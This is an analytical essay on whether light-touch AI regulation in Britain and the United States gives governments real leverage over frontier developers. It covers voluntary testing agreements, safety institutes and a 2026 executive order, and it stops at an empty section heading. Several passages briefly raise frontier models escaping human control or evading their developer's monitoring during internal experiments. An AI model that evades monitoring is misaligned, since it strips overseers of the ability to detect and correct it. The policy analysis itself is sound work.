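# Whether light-touch AI regulation has gained leverage over frontier developers

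## Light-touch AI regulation, frontier risk and what counts as leverage

Light-touch AI regulation relies on broad principles, existing regulators and voluntary measures, and places few or no new legal duties on AI developers. Britain set out a detailed version in March 2023, and the United States and several other countries have at times taken a similar approach. It works most naturally where AI is part of another product. For example, the financial regulator covers a tool that scores loan applicants, and the medicines regulator covers software that reads medical scans. But no particular regulator covers the most capable general-purpose models, and some of the harms that people fear from them would be catastrophic.

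Light-touch governments responded to that problem mainly by setting up public testing bodies and asking companies to cooperate with them. Critics and defenders of this approach disagree about whether it gave governments leverage, meaning the ability to make a developer do something it otherwise would not.

### Frontier models and frontier risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build them. Policy papers from 2023 often use the broader term "foundation model", which covers any model trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

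Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise Britain's AI safety summit as the Prime Minister's representative, said OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He expected investment in the next generation of models to be 10 to 100 times that amount.

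Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI models, for example through a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of human control over an AI system. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how a case for separate frontier rules emerged in 2023. The most capable models needed ever more computing power, so a government could confine its rules to a handful of them and leave most AI companies alone. Critics objected that such rules would concentrate power and that the dangers were speculative.

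Regulation by sector and by use handles frontier risk badly, in large part because it acts too late. A regulator that looks at uses steps in once somebody uses a model, but a dangerous ability may exist as soon as training ends. Clifford told the committee that neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do. If the developer then publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can take them back. The firm that deploys the model is also poorly placed to fix the problem. A small business that builds a product on someone else's model can hardly test that model for knowledge of bioweapons, and a fault in the model can spread quickly to every product that depends on it.

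The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Clifford argued at the same hearing that, outside frontier general-purpose AI, the technology mostly enlarges familiar problems. People faked pictures of politicians before AI made it easier, and a medicine has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. On that view, existing regulators need staff and skills more than new powers. But Clifford excluded general-purpose AI from this argument, and Emran Mian, the senior official who testified alongside him, also said that "the gap has been on the safety side".

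### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy to Parliament), named five principles for every sector:

- safety, which also covers technical security and reliable working
- transparency about when and how an AI system is used, and explanations of its decisions, as far as the context calls for them
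- fairness, which rules out unfair discrimination and harm to people's legal rights
- accountability, with clear responsibility for each system and effective oversight of it
- contestability, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision by an AI system and seek redress

The government gave these principles no legal force of their own. It expected existing regulators to apply them using their current powers, and it rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and would probably conflict with them. Rules would depend on how AI was used and in what context. For example, software that spots surface scratches on machinery carries little risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a clothing shop's chatbot needs less scrutiny than similar technology used in medical diagnosis.

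Ministers avoided new law partly because they thought rigid requirements would hold back innovation and slow government's response as the technology changed. They also wanted better evidence first, and cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, which had warned against rushed regulation. Finally, they worried about small firms, which often cannot afford both to comply with complicated rules and to build products.

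When Parliament had time, ministers might later require regulators to show "due regard" to the principles, but they would drop this plan if the voluntary version proved good enough. The duty would have applied to regulators and placed no direct obligation on developers. Some regulators had already said that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles.

The UK government conceded that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover large language models directly, and that this made them hard to govern. It proposed that a new central risk team monitor improbable but severe dangers, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity risks from AI. It also raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size, possibly measured by the computing power used in training, but it gave officials no new power over developers. It called specific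 action on foundation models "premature" and warned that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation.

Critics attacked this point. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, predicted "toothless exhortation" from sector regulators and a complete failure to regulate AI development where no regulator existed, as Ritchie and colleagues record. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was gentler in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023). It welcomed the white paper as a first effort, but judged that the paper already risked falling behind the technology and asked for a tightly focused AI bill. The government's legislative programme in November contained no such bill.

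### What Bletchley Park added

By then ministers were also pursuing AI safety internationally. Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They assigned frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

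A smaller group of governments and companies reached the understanding on testing the next day. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also joined. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. Clifford said that the organisers had always intended this session for countries with a history of security cooperation, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

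Accounts differ on how strong the group's agreement was. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the participants had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models.

*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's text of the understanding, is looser. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure, within their own laws, that outside evaluations took place, and they planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Tests "should" happen before and after release. The text does not require companies to hand over models, specify when testers receive them or what form of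 access they get, or block a release after a bad result.

Six days later Clifford confirmed the weaker reading. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the understanding was "not a law" and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. Three leading developers had promised access over the summer, and the detailed contracts were still being negotiated. Officials wanted each model in the form the public would get, not its weights, plus an assurance that developers would not use the testers' questions in later models.

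Stronger ideas also came up at the summit. According to the UK government's summary, several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another proposal was for "gates", under which governments would presume a model dangerous until someone had shown it to be safe. The summit left both ideas for later meetings. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not legislated by July 2025.

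To carry out the tests, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 ("the UK institute"). A safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models, research ways to make them safe, and share what they learn with officials, companies and other countries. The UK institute had £100 million for its first two financial years. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would examine whether models could help attackers, damage society or escape human control, and whether the models' safeguards worked.

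One argument for a public body was that some national security tests require secrets only governments hold. Another concerned developers' incentives. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival in chatbots, but Clifford expected much greater commercial pressure next time, because each month of testing delays a product's release.

The founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. These limits are in some tension with a UK government press release on the summit, which announced a move away from letting companies alone judge safety. Governments had gained a second opinion on safety, but developers still decided whether to release their systems.

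### Five levels of government power

A second opinion can still matter a great deal, or hardly at all. Five levels of power help to tell the cases apart.

| Level | Plain example | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: officials learn facts that the developer has not published | A company tells a ministry how much computing power it used to train a new model | Officials hold such facts before release, including from companies that would rather not share them |
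| Access: officials examine the model themselves | Government scientists question an unreleased chatbot about dangerous viruses | A dated record shows government staff testing a named model before its release |
| Influence on the product: official findings change the model or its safeguards | A company strengthens a filter after government testers get around it | The product differs before and after the test, and records tie the change to the finding |
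| Power to delay or stop: officials can hold back a release | A ministry tells a company to postpone a launch, and the company does so | A launch moves or ends against the company's wishes because of an official decision |
| Power to punish: officials can impose a cost for misconduct | A regulator fines a company that hid a test result | A company pays a penalty, or changes its conduct under a credible legal threat |

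The levels do not always build on one another. A government might have the power to fine a developer without ever having seen one of its unreleased models. It can also have access without leverage, because a company may be glad of free expert testing. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the UK institute for running large-scale tests as soon as it received a model. His remarks are good evidence of access, but they don't show what would happen if Anthropic preferred to refuse.

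Influence is the hardest level to establish. A company that fixes a flaw after a government test might have found the flaw itself, or might have fixed it willingly because the fix was easy. A burdensome change that its own staff had previously rejected would be much stronger evidence. At the top two levels, by contrast, leverage is easy to miss. An effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so an absence of fines proves little unless one also examines the law and the company's behaviour.

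### Two answers and the evidence for them

One view is that voluntary arrangements have dealt with frontier risk, because testers get early access to models, companies act on what the testers find, and new law would add little. The opposing view is that the arrangements gave officials access but no power of enforcement, because officials may examine a model but the company decides what to change, when to release it and whether to let them examine it again.

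The UK institute (AISI)'s description of its own work suggests the first answer. It reports privileged access to companies' development methods, which lets it "support their safety-related decisions". But such support is compatible with either answer. We can tell the two apart only when a tester and a developer disagree about something expensive, so one such dispute is better evidence than a long run of smooth tests.

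Official texts show what powers a government has, but not whether it has used them. Testing records give more direct evidence of what happened, though the people who write them also choose what to publish. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said early on that it aimed to release only "a select portion" of its results and would keep details of its methods confidential. Audits of whether companies kept their promises, which cover early failures to give access, depend heavily on what companies disclose and can reward good paperwork.

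Two conflicts in 2026, one over an American export order and the other over Britain's loss of early access to new models, put real strain on the arrangements, but two unresolved cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Binding laws offer a comparison, but they are new. The same companies also answer to several governments at once, so observers can easily credit one government's persuasion for a change that another government's law forced.

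## What British policy documents promise and authorise

In February 2024 British ministers accepted that they might one day need to impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. Its frontier AI policy consisted mostly of intentions, requests and offers of help, while the law officials could enforce dealt mainly with how people use AI.

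### The promised bill

In February 2024, the Conservative government responded to its consultation on the white paper. Ministers kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, but conceded that highly capable general-purpose models might need something more. They expected every country to legislate on AI eventually, once it understood the risks better. Before legislating themselves, they wanted to be sure that existing safeguards and voluntary measures fell short, and that they could target new rules narrowly enough to avoid harming innovation and competition. The response imposed no duties on developers and only described the conditions under which duties might follow.

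Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A manifesto has no legal force, and Labour softened the promise after taking office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The list of bills published with the speech did not include an AI bill.

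That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned bill would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and move the UK institute to arm's length from ministers. But the government postponed it, and by mid-2025 ministers were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

The 2026–27 session of Parliament also began without a frontier AI bill. According to Westminster Brief's copy of the Commons record for 20 May 2026, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI Bill was. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI opportunities action plan, a programme to spread the use of AI and build up the British AI industry, but he did not mention a bill.

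*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said in the autumn he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Lawyers did not accept the copyright argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS, whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other people's work without a licence, the owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime.

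British copyright law also does little to restrict training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence of training in Britain. So even if Narayan were right about copyright, the rule would cover only models trained in Britain, and the frontier models that worry British officials mostly come from elsewhere.

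### A directorate without powers of its own

Without a bill, the UK's AI Security Institute has no basis in statute. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department, so it is part of a ministry and not a separate regulator. Ministers can therefore reshape it by announcement.

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said it would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on freedom of speech or bias. He also announced a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

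Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities that the staff had always had, and he kept loss of control on the agenda, citing a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves. The statement changed the institute's emphasis and its partners inside government but gave it no new powers over companies.

Kyle also wanted the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute can test open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download them, but only after their release. It can test a closed model before release only if the company agrees.

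Narayan defended this arrangement a year later, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, Narayan said that its access to models before release was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to reform its design, though he would keep the question under review.

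That was a fair answer while the institute had access. But companies gave that access voluntarily, and in the autumn the institute lost early access to new models for 17 days after the White House intervened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could change that.

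The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, most of whose members were from the governing party, reached the same view of the law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report said that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It added that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagreed about safety.

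After the institute's first £100 million, ministers provided £200 million at the last Spending Review and another £500 million in the 2026 Budget, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But the £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the government did not say how much of it would go to testing frontier models.

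Staff numbers are harder to establish. In an early account of its recruitment, AISI reported over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has hired them on salaries below those in the private sector. Good staff give companies a reason to want the institute's tests, which probably explains much of its access, but they are less help with a company that does not want to be examined.

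### What the companies signed

The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Such memoranda record what each side intends to do, and the parties usually word them so that no court can enforce them.

Much of the content of the memoranda has little to do with frontier risk. The parties agreed to explore the use of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, investment in British infrastructure, alongside continued cooperation with the institute. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Google DeepMind has a further memorandum with the institute on joint research. No company promised in these documents to hand over every new model by a set date or to wait for the testers' findings before releasing it.

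Day-to-day testing needs more detailed contracts, like those officials were negotiating at the time of the Bletchley summit. A contract might well bind both sides to secrecy. It could even oblige a company to provide one model but leave it free to refuse the next. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that access is not guaranteed, which suggests that no agreement has removed that freedom.

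Even an unenforceable promise can influence a company. Breaking one in public would be embarrassing, and frontier developers want British customers, including the government. They may cooperate with testers partly to stay on good terms with ministers. That would be a kind of leverage, but nobody could detect it by reading a memorandum.

### International standards first

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave frontier risk more political importance but did not change the legal position. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and belonged to elected governments (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). He announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

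The aim was a single set of global principles and standards. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish report of the speech, adds that Burnham wanted the principles and standards to secure transparency and access. British law gives officials no power to demand either from developers. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

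The AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. In it, the institute's staff warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. They also thought that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. They proposed to work with developers and others on better technical practices, which could later inform formal standards.

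The institute was explicitly "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and it has no legal power to mandate anything. A voluntary standard could still matter in the long run. Engineers may adopt it because it works, and a later law could refer to it, which is quicker than inventing a new one. But until a law or a contract refers to the standard, a developer can ignore it without penalty.

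On 29 November the institute's directors sent Burnham a sharper warning, about companies that use AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

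Burnham responded with four principles for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety:

- people can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. This would go well beyond testing a model shortly before release, because outsiders could see how a company uses its own unreleased systems. So far, the Prime Minister's Office has said only that he "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

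Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked whether the companies would accept the principles. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his proposals had come partly from talks with the leading companies, some of which were worried and wanted governments to intervene. This is encouraging, but agreeing with a general principle commits a company to little.

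Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, discussing a British AI Bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The government had set no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, it had responded to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' call for comprehensive AI legislation by stressing the role of existing regulators.

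The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not laws, so a British duty that waits for the compact depends on governments that may never agree. The most important of these is the United States, where most frontier developers are based and whose president has already rejected global control.

### Powers at the point of use

British data protection, equality and consumer law apply to AI as they do to any other technology. People harmed by an automated decision can often complain to a regulator or go to court. Narayan told MPs in May that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use".

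Ministers took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend the Online Safety Act 2023's rules on illegal content to more chatbots. The 2023 Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for breaches. It covered search engines and services on which users interact with each other, which left out some chatbots. Narayan called the new powers "permissive" while the bill was before Parliament, meaning that ministers do not have to use them.

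These rules could force a frontier developer to change a product. OpenAI and Google run chatbots in Britain and also build the models behind them, so a duty on the chatbot applies to the model's developer. But the duty concerns illegal content. A model could help an expert design a pathogen, or evade its developer's monitoring during an internal experiment, without giving a member of the public an illegal answer.

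Regulators also intervene too late for some risks. In February the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system because of serious risks from its design and development. He pointed to conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that regulators otherwise mostly check compliance after release. Checking after release works tolerably well for a biased hiring tool, which a regulator can order a company to correct, but it can't prevent damage from a model that is still inside the laboratory.

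Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, illustrate the delay. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million of them. Narayan replied that some of those instances were already illegal. Both could be right, because police and regulators can enforce a ban on an image even if testers have no way to hold back the model.

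The focus on use has one exception. Narayan said that the government had created a distinct criminal liability for model developers over the ability to produce child sexual abuse material. This liability depends on what a model can do, even if nobody has yet used it to hurt a particular victim. So ministers do not object in principle to regulating capabilities. They have done it for one harm where action has broad political support, but have not extended the approach to biological weapons or loss of control.

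The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures would protect computers and essential services from attackers, but would not restrict which models a developer may train on those computers. Burnham acknowledged that the bill would not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI.

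The government also seems to lack a complete list of what its laws miss. In 2023, a Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. When Onwurah asked about it in 2026, Narayan said he had not seen a single study across the whole field, and instead described how his department had found and filled the gap over chatbots. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since produced its own list of ten gaps, including model access, incident reporting and the power to halt a deployment.

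### The five levels on paper

The written powers are weakest where frontier risk is the concern.

| Level | What British texts provide for frontier models | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests for openness, and voluntary briefings | A duty to report dangerous capabilities or incidents |
| Access | Voluntary testing by a well-funded public body | A right to see a model before release |
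| Influence on the product | Advice from testers; possible duties on chatbots over illegal content | A duty to act on what testers find about catastrophic risks |
| Power to delay or stop | No general power over release | Any means to hold back a model that seems too dangerous |
| Power to punish | Penalties for specific unlawful content and uses | A penalty for refusing a test or ignoring its result |

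At the first two levels, practice can be much better than the law. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before he appeared in Parliament, and he may have learned things he could not have obtained under any statute. Companies can also give testers more access than they have promised, but they can equally give less. A minister who learns something only because a chief executive chose to mention it cannot easily know what the chief executive left out.

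Official documents reveal little about the institute's influence on developers. Narayan said that the institute helps developers reduce risks before release, but a company might accept nearly all of its advice without any policy text recording it.

There is less doubt about the upper two levels, because a government needs legal authority to block a release or fine a company. Ministers could still press a developer in private to delay a launch, and the developer might agree. If it refused, ministers would have to find a breach of a law written for another purpose, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any such law.

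## What American orders and testing agreements authorise

Most frontier developers are American companies, so the US government can reach them more easily than the British government can. But as in Britain, the American orders and testing agreements on frontier models invite companies to show their models to officials and don't require them to. The main differences from Britain are that an intelligence agency now has a central role in deciding which models matter, and that the president can use older laws, such as export controls, if a company will not cooperate.

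### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It placed the new body in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST cannot license or fine AI companies, so the institute had to ask them for models.

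In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that provided for the US AI Safety Institute to have access to their major new models before and after release. The institute's staff would study what the models could do and suggest safety improvements, working with their British counterparts. Separately, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs.

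Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made American dominance in AI the goal and directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind any measure under Biden's order that conflicted with that goal. The testing agreements survived, probably because they imposed no duties for a deregulating president to repeal.

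In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation, but the centre kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, assigned work to federal agencies but imposed no duties on companies. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and assess models from rival countries.

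### What companies give the testers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes this as a policy shift by an administration that had favoured a hands-off approach, although officials said the partnerships built on agreements made under Biden. CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements brought the total to five companies, and neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2026 one named Meta.

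The agreements let government staff test models before and after their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are useful because a publicly available chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Refusals alone don't show whether the model lacks the knowledge, and an attacker might later find a way around them. In 2023, British officials had asked only for the versions that the public would get.

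The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Government experts cannot type some useful questions into a company's ordinary systems because the questions themselves would reveal secrets, such as how a real weapon works. Specialists from several agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This isn't evidence that the government kept any of those models off the market, since companies hold models back for many reasons of their own.

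If a test finds something dangerous, the company decides what to do about it. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits of the agreements, and its announcement mentions no duty to fix a fault, postpone a release or return for another test. CAISI's staff could still tell the White House about a bad result, and a company might rather repair its model than argue with the president's advisers, but that pressure would come from outside the agreement.

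### Executive Order 14409

The day before CAISI's announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing an executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot create legal duties for private companies that Congress has not authorised. Trump abandoned a draft in May and signed a revised version on 2 June. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the signed order "light-touch" in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

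Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, sets out a route for a new model:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision after consulting other officials.
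3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Publishing the benchmark would help developers train their models to the test and might show attackers which skills to look for, but keeping it secret leaves companies unsure of the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risks are public. Officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate", and they have no deadline for answering a developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that a company would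 have limited ability to challenge a designation. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, lead the work, while Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has only a consulting role, through NIST. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA surely knows more about hacking than NIST does. But a policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the same authority would set the standard and check models against it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

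The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks and electricity companies on 1 October and to everyone else in November, the government could have it from 1 September, about two months before the public. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer ten days or none.

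The draft that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order's 30-day window makes participation cheaper for companies, which lose sales while a finished model waits. It also gives testers a third of the time to find a problem and leaves the developer less time to repair it before the partners receive the model. The change mattered less than it would have in a law, though, because the order is voluntary and developers can refuse a review of either length.

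Joint selection of partners may be the most consequential step, because early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a software company, and officials now have a say in who gets it. The order does not specify whose choice prevails when the developer and the government disagree, or whether an allied government can be a partner. Both gaps mattered later in 2026, when the White House intervened over who could see new models.

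Section 3 ends by ruling out its use to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so officials cannot cite it to make a developer wait for approval. This protection applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The administration used one of those laws, on exports, against Anthropic in the same month.

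Ropes & Gray also warned that the voluntary steps could become expectations that companies feel unable to ignore. A large customer, or a court after an accident, might ask why a developer skipped the review. The government is also a large customer, and under a separate directive described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, testing and verification "shall be implemented" for AI systems used in national security. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has a reason to cooperate with government testers, even on steps the June order leaves optional.

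The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses a test or releases a model against the NSA's advice. Its only mention of punishment is in section 4, which directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### An unpublished framework

OpenAI said within days that it would follow the order, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. But officials had not yet written the detailed terms. Their deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

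In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the episode showed nobody had defined when the 30-day period begins, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends. The article argues that a company should be free to release its model when the period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

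Officials finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed companies on the finished version. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia among the participants. xAI is not on that list, which may be incomplete. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

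The White House then declined to publish the framework. The June order had made the cyber benchmark classified but did not require the framework to be secret. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that developers outside the group might have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen.

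Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with restricted staff access and detailed logs. These are mostly government promises to protect the companies' property, so the terms known so far constrain the testers more than the companies. The order had already asked for rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. Developers have good reason to want such protection, since a thief who copied an unreleased model from a government computer could do enormous damage.

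The framework excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, although review before release would be especially useful for these models because they cannot be recalled. The exclusion probably reflects a wish to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing alone does not show that Huang obtained the exclusion.

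Vague definitions can help the government, because a developer that isn't sure whether its model counts may consult officials to be safe. But vague definitions also make it hard to prove that a company has broken its word. Secrecy makes this harder still, since a company can hardly be embarrassed over a promise the public has never read. The framework was unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

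By then some critics thought that "voluntary" no longer described the arrangement accurately. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto AI model licensing system" and asked whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. A licensing system normally has public criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, but the American arrangement gives developers none of these. If officials can in practice hold up a release, they have more leverage than the text of the order gives them, and companies have less protection than they would under an ordinary licensing law.

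### The September accord

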